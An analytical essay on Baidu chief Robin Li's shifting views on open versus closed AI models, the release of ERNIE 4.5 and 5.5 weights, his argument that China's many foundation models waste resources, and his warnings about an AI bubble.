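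Evidence from soon after the forecast counts against it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the world's best chatbots and cost a fraction as much to develop, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025). Li had warned in September that models can be tuned to do well on tests and still disappoint in use. That is a fair warning, but Baidu put R1 into its own search engine, so it evidently found the model useful.

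The worldwide comparison is also hard to separate from nationality, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. Li told Campbell that China was probably two or three generations behind in AI chips, which may explain some of the gap. Inside China, where companies face more similar limits, staying closed did not keep Baidu ahead. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken ERNIE Bot in popularity, and that Qwen and DeepSeek had won more recognition among developers worldwide. I think the forecast was wrong about China, at least as a guide to what Baidu should do.

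### How Baidu changed course

Li explained the change on an earnings call on 18 February 2025. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity, as Li Dan (2025) reports in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*. Robin Li called the coming ERNIE 4.5 Baidu's best model ever and said the decision to open it also reflected confidence in Baidu's technology.

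Baidu open-sourced the ERNIE 4.5 series on 30 June 2025, the date it had set. TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) lists ten models, the largest with 424 billion parameters. The Decoder called the move a major reversal and said Li wanted to let developers build applications without high costs or proprietary lock-in. Critics had worried about lock-in in 2024, when Caixin noted concern about relying on Baidu's platforms.

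The next large release, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, came on 5 November 2026. It has 280 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which keeps it cheap to run. It has not had the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) says the company hopes to spare developers the cost of large-scale pre-training. A finished version, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, went on sale as a service about a week later, and Baidu published its weights on 24 November.

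| Model | How people can get it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (ten models) | Download since 30 June 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Download since 5 November 2026 | Baidu's own |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Baidu's service, or download since 24 November 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 | Not among Baidu's open collections in early November 2026 | None for the weights |

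The raw and finished versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash have different licences. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) says the raw model has an open-source licence, but TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) identifies the licence as Baidu's own agreement and advises reading the terms before any commercial use. The finished model has the less restrictive Apache licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

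Baidu seems to be keeping its larger flagships closed. ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 are missing from the collections listed beside Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash*. The industry usually uses "Flash" for a line that balances ability against speed and cost, as Leiphone (雷峰网) explains in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026). But a newer efficient model can beat an older large one, so it is hard to say which model is Baidu's strongest without a direct comparison of 5.1 and 5.5 Flash. On 12 November 2026 Li promised to keep investing in more advanced foundation models, National Business Daily (每经网) reports in *百度发布两款文心应用模型* (2026). In the remarks quoted there, he doesn't say whether Baidu will publish them.

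### What Li kept and what he dropped

Li has dropped the claim that opening a model achieves very little, and now treats openness as a good way to find customers. He told Campbell that it brings attention and makes people more willing to try the model, though he didn't think open source was "the key for value creation".

He has also stopped saying that closed models are cheaper. In the same interview, he used a very small model as his example of an open model and a large, expensive one as his example of a closed model. He said either could be the right choice if it created much more value than it cost. In 2024 he had told staff that open models had no commercial advantage in efficiency or cost.

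Li still makes the Linux argument when he says that outsiders can't replicate an open-weight model, but he no longer uses it as a reason to keep ERNIE closed. Baidu now partly answers the argument by inviting outsiders, on its page for the raw model, to try their own training methods from a common starting point and measure what each one adds. Unlike in Linux development, Baidu won't merge their improvements into the original model, but outsiders can still learn a good deal from these experiments.

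Li never withdrew his argument about money, and if the flagships are still closed, Baidu may still be acting on it. But Baidu's recent results suggest that a company can publish models and earn money from running them. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's revenue from outside customers paying by the token on its model platform was more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. The platform also sells other companies' models, and the report doesn't give the starting revenue, so the growth doesn't prove that opening ERNIE was profitable, but it does make it difficult to maintain that *only* closed models make money.

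Baidu has opened an exchange where customers can buy tokens from more than 100 suppliers. 紫牛新闻's *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果* (2026) reports that when Li introduced it in November, he complained that the same model was expensive from one seller and cheap from another. Some of those sellers may be reselling access to closed models, but open weights also allow sellers to compete to offer the same model, which Li's 2024 cost argument had left out.

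Li has consistently said that applications matter more than models. In Shanghai he called open and closed models equally useless without applications, and he said much the same on the 2025 earnings call. If he believes that most of the value will come from applications, Baidu loses less by giving away a model than his 2024 speeches implied, and he could have concluded this a year before DeepSeek's success.

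### Equal access through an interface

At the 2019 session of the CPPCC, Li explained how a company could offer equal access, one of his four principles, without giving away its technology, as Huanqiu (环球网) reports in *人工智能更好发展需做到平台化、接口化* (2019). He called for common platforms that anyone could use without barriers. Companies would let others call their capabilities directly through interfaces, while protecting user data, source code and intellectual property. Society would first define who could obtain which information and capabilities.

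A closed model with an API fits this description closely, so his position in 2024 was at least consistent with his own idea of equal access. The idea has merit, because a village clinic that can't afford sixteen GPUs gets nothing from a free download but can pay for a few hundred requests. Leiphone gives the full peak price of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview as 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens.

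But customers who use a model through an interface depend on its owner, who can raise the price, withdraw the model or start competing with them. Li recognised the worry about competition. According to the Chinese headline on Sina Technology's report of his April 2024 speech, he promised that Baidu would never take developers' livelihoods. A developer who has downloaded a model under an Apache licence needs that promise much less.

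The interface in his 2019 plan also mainly protects data that the platform already holds. To use the interface, a customer has to send the platform new data, which for Xue's psychological chatbot might include what people say about their worst moments. The team can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines.

I think closed models fit a weak version of the principle, that everyone should be able to buy the same service, but not the stronger Guiyang version, that a few large companies should not have the technology to themselves. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview comes closer to the Guiyang version because small customers can rent it from Baidu and larger ones can run it without Baidu's permission.

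### The missing argument from safety

Li's reported reasons for keeping models closed, or for opening them, do not include safety. The full text of the September 2024 session does not mention it. In an account of the April speech, Liu notes that publishing Llama 2 reduced Meta's control over security, but this is the reporter's own remark, not Li's.

The omission is strange for someone who calls "safe and controllable" the highest principle of AI, because safety is one of the best arguments for closed models. A developer can watch how people use a closed model, fix it or switch it off. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the model's refusals. But there is also a good safety argument for open models. According to the journal article that classed Llama as having closed data, openness helps independent bodies audit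 a model's safety and accuracy.

Li had never used the safety argument, so he did not have to answer it when he changed his mind. Safety matters more for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base than for a finished assistant. After pre-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Baidu published this one before that stage, which leaves the job to whoever downloads it. The added danger is probably small, because DeepSeek had already released a comparable raw model. Baidu could have made that argument when it published the weights, but its introduction to the model is about efficiency and the cost of training.

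## Why Li says too many foundation models waste resources

Li argued at the X-Lake Forum in Shenzhen on 15 November 2023 that most companies have no good reason to train their own model, because applications matter more than models. He called repeatedly building foundation models "a huge waste of social resources", in the South China Morning Post's translation. He said China needed a million "AI-native" applications, meaning products built around what AI newly makes possible, but not a hundred big models. By his count, Chinese developers had launched 238 large language models by October, up from 79 in June, yet he said the public knew hardly any successful applications.

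Li repeated the argument in Beijing that December, according to TMTPost's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*. In March 2024, he called the constant launching of models "repetitive labor" (TechNode, 2024).

### What the argument assumes

Li's conclusion depends on four claims:

- Training a foundation model uses scarce chips and a lot of money.
- Most of the models duplicate one another, and few people use them.
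- People get value from applications, not from a model on its own.
- The market will shrink to a few models anyway.

Chips were scarce because American export rules limited what Chinese companies could buy. In Shenzhen, Li criticised unnamed companies and cities for hoarding advanced chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. Tom Worthington, writing on an Australian mailing list, objected that wasted training does little harm if entrepreneurs lose only their own money and not grants or the public's investments (Worthington (2024), in *Business is unsustainable for the 100+ LLMs competing in China*). That would be a good answer if chips were plentiful, but when supply is limited, chips bought to train a useless model are unavailable to everyone else.

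But Baidu had a stockpile of AI chips too, and six days after the speech Li told analysts that it could keep ERNIE Bot improving for another year or two, according to TMTPost's *Baidu Says Chip Reserves Can Power its AI Chatbot*. He doesn't seem to have said how many of the other companies' chips sat idle, which would have been the best evidence of waste. By November 2026 he was saying that computing power was in short supply worldwide, so it would be hard to argue now that much of it is unused. A shortage does make each pointless training run more harmful to everyone else.

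The number of models is a poor measure of duplication. Most open Chinese models in 2023 had between 6 and 13 billion parameters, while the South China Morning Post gives 175 billion for ChatGPT. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a hundred models of 7 billion parameters would need about as much as four of 175 billion if each were trained on the same amount of text. Li's real complaint was that the new models would be useless, because he thought they had too few parameters and too little data to develop "emergent abilities", such as doing a task after seeing only a few prompts.

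Li also claimed that developers called ERNIE through its interface more often than the other 200 models combined. If so, hardly anyone was using most of them. But on the earnings call six days later, he said a large and rising number of ERNIE's queries came from Baidu's own products (Baidu's *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023)). It is unclear whether his comparison included those queries.

Li supported his forecast of a smaller market by comparing foundation models to operating systems (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Many developers write applications for a few operating systems, and he expected the same with AI. He also told analysts that the chip shortage could force Chinese models to consolidate. The comparison with operating systems is weaker than it looks because an application that sends text to one language model can often switch to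 another with modest changes. Moving a phone app to another operating system usually means rewriting much of it, which discourages developers from switching.

The number of models also kept rising after his warning. 扬帆出海, a Chinese business site, cites a count by a state research academy that implies about 478 Chinese models within two years of ChatGPT's release. The two counts may use different definitions, but they don't suggest that the field was shrinking. In November 2025 Li told Campbell that he still expected "only a few foundation models" to be left eventually, and more model developers to move to applications. He may be right, but if the market will remove the surplus by itself, it is less clear why he needed to urge developers to stop.

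### What Li conceded in Shanghai

At the Shanghai conference in July 2024 where he also defended closed models, Li acknowledged that the race to build foundation models, which the Chinese industry calls the "war of a hundred models", had improved China's ability to catch up with the world's best models. But he said it had also wasted an enormous amount of computing power (周, 史 and colleagues, 2024). "Shocking announcements today, epic updates tomorrow," he complained, and asked where the practical applications were (Chen, 2024, *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*).

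If the race helped China catch up, as Li conceded, it was not simply a waste. To support his argument, he would have to show that the computing power cost more than the progress was worth, but he did not try to compare the two.

### Baidu's interest in fewer rivals

An industry with a million applications and a handful of models would have suited Baidu well. It was the first big Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot like ChatGPT, and it had released ERNIE 4.0 a month before the Shenzhen speech. On the November 2023 call, Li said that ERNIE would succeed as more applications built on it succeeded. More than 10,000 companies were already using ERNIE through its interface each month.

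Baidu also made money from the activity Li was criticising. On the same call, he said that Baidu's cloud business was helping customers build their own models efficiently. He could defend this by saying that companies determined to train a model should at least do it well.

None of this makes Li's argument wrong, and the policy he proposed is better than the slogan. He asked the government to support demand by encouraging companies to use big models in new applications. When officials subsidise use, application builders choose the models, so officials don't have to decide which ones should survive. Baidu would have gained from such a policy at first, but a newcomer with a better model could have taken its customers.

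### DeepSeek and the case for many attempts

Nobody knew in 2023 which teams would succeed. Jiang notes in *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* that DeepSeek, a start-up founded that year by a hedge fund manager, shook up the world market with its low-cost models. Its success also persuaded Baidu to open ERNIE. If DeepSeek had followed the advice Li gave in Shenzhen, it would have stopped before releasing the models that made it famous.

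Suppose each team has a 1% chance of finding a much cheaper way to build a good model. With five teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 200 teams, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes the teams try different things. If most of them only copy the leaders, as Li believed, they add very little. If each team's chance is one in 10,000, the chance that any of the 200 succeeds is only about 2%. So Li's argument works only if someone can tell the hopeless teams from the promising ones in advance.

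Li has also given a reason to doubt that anyone can know in advance which foundation models will waste resources. "Innovation cannot be planned. You just don't know when and where innovation comes," he said in Dubai on 11 February 2025, according to the World Governments Summit's *Baidu’s Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025). He said people can only create an environment that favours it. He also said that "you just cannot stop investing" while the technology moves so fast (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*).

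Li's remarks in Dubai and Shenzhen could be consistent if he means that leaders should keep investing and weak imitators should stop, but in November 2023 DeepSeek would have been hard to distinguish from the imitators. Li accepted a similar point about companies in general in October 2024, when he compared AI with the dot-com boom and said that probably 1% of the companies would become huge and create a lot of value, Asia Financial reports. If nobody can identify that 1% beforehand, finding it involves funding many companies that fail.

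### What application builders gained and lost

Competition between models has also helped the people building applications, whom Li wanted to help. He said in Dubai that the cost of large language models had fallen by more than 90% within a year. Two months later, Baidu halved the price of its ERNIE X1 Turbo model to 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens, roughly a quarter of the price of DeepSeek's R1, according to DIGITIMES. A company whose application produces a billion output tokens a month would pay 4,000 yuan for them, compared with about 16,000 yuan using R1. Better engineering explains much of the fall in costs, but a model developer with few rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

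The race has had a drawback for application developers, though. In April 2025 Li said that vendors had launched or updated more than 100 large models in two quarters, and that developers feared their applications would soon be obsolete (TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*). A company that has spent months working around one model's weaknesses may find that the next model doesn't have them. This wasted work is probably a better argument against the race than the number of models, although just three vendors releasing models quickly could cause the same problem.

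### The pyramid

By November 2025 Li was describing the whole AI industry as a pyramid. He told Campbell that chips take most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much, and applications even less. He called this "unhealthy" and said that AI was "just a bubble" unless applications created much more value to sustain the investment in models and chips.

To see why Li worries, suppose model developers spend $100 on chips in a year and take in $10 from customers. Investors have to cover the $90 shortfall, before any other costs. If revenue doubles every year while chip spending stays at $100, revenue overtakes spending in the fifth year, after $250 of total losses. If spending also doubles every year, the gap doubles too.

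However, the pyramid is only alarming if "value" means revenue. It could instead mean what each layer keeps after paying the layer below. For example, final customers could pay $115 for applications, whose makers would keep $5 and pay $110 for models. The model developers would keep $10 and pay $100 for chips. Chips would still take most of the value, in the proportions Li described, but nobody would lose money on purchases from the layer below. A lopsided split between the layers therefore doesn't show whether the spending can last, because that depends on how much final customers pay in total.

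Li's ideal is an inverted pyramid, in which models produce ten times the value of the chips and applications a hundred times (青山 (2025), in *李彦宏:AI产业结构正转变为健康的“倒金字塔”*). For $100 of chips, models would produce $1,000 and applications $10,000, far more than anyone needs to break even. These ratios make more sense if he is counting benefits that customers don't pay for. His example in Shanghai was a courier company whose customers can book a delivery with a picture or a sentence, which cut the average booking time from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. Over a million orders, that saves about 45,000 hours. This helps customers, but the courier company may not earn anything extra from it, and Baidu needs revenue to pay for chips.

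### Baidu's own duplicate models

Li's best evidence against duplication comes from inside Baidu. At the Baidu World conference on 12 November 2026, he said that when large models first appeared, the company's engineers were keen on fine-tuning open models, which means training them further on examples of a particular job. The results were good at first but soon fell behind when the models were upgraded (新浪网's *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (2026)). Baidu then barred its business departments from training models and gave the work to one specialist team. When AI agents became fashionable, the departments again rushed to work on them, spread their resources thinly and succeeded less often. Baidu responded by holding monthly meetings where it pushed them to do fewer things.

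This is a good warning for any company that plans to fine-tune a model. If a department fine-tunes a model to raise its accuracy on a task from 70% to 80%, and the next version scores 85% without fine-tuning, the department has wasted that training, though it can reuse its examples on the new model.

Baidu's experience is weaker evidence about a whole country. The departments were adapting existing models, which is a much smaller job than building a foundation model. Baidu's management can also see what every department is doing and pays for all of it, while nobody had that view of the 238 models in 2023. And if Baidu's single team makes a bad choice, Chinese customers can go to Alibaba or DeepSeek, which they couldn't do if those companies had also stopped building models.

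### The bubble warning of November 2026

Five days later, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, Li said that AI spending had not yet significantly raised most companies' revenue or profit. Unless this changed, he warned, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality" (AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026)). Competition in the lower layers was fierce, and cloud rents and token use were rising fast, but applications were spreading more slowly than he had expected, according to 财新网's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构* (2026). The warning is milder than his view in October 2024, when he called a bubble inevitable.

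Li says progress is slow because companies have not reorganised. Factories installed electric motors before anyone had invented the assembly line, he said, and until then electricity added little to GDP (东方财富网's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期 不解决可能变成泡沫* (2026)). The comparison is reasonable, and it implies that low profits today don't prove AI is a bubble. But investors could run out of patience first and lose a great deal of money on a technology that later turns out to be as useful as Li hopes.

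Li has not been consistent about how soon AI should make a profit. At Baidu World, he and Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo, agreed that it was too early to discuss the return on AI spending, according to 中华网's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026). That may be fair for one company's early experiments, but he has also called the lack of profits the most urgent problem of the year.

Baidu's own figures show the same difficulty. In a year, the number of AI agents active inside the company each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the number of tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million (TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026)). These figures measure activity rather than profit, which is Li's test. The day before the summit, Baidu reported its sixth consecutive quarterly fall in revenue. Li said that a growing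 share of Baidu's profit came from renting out GPUs (凤凰网's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026)), a business near the bottom of his pyramid.
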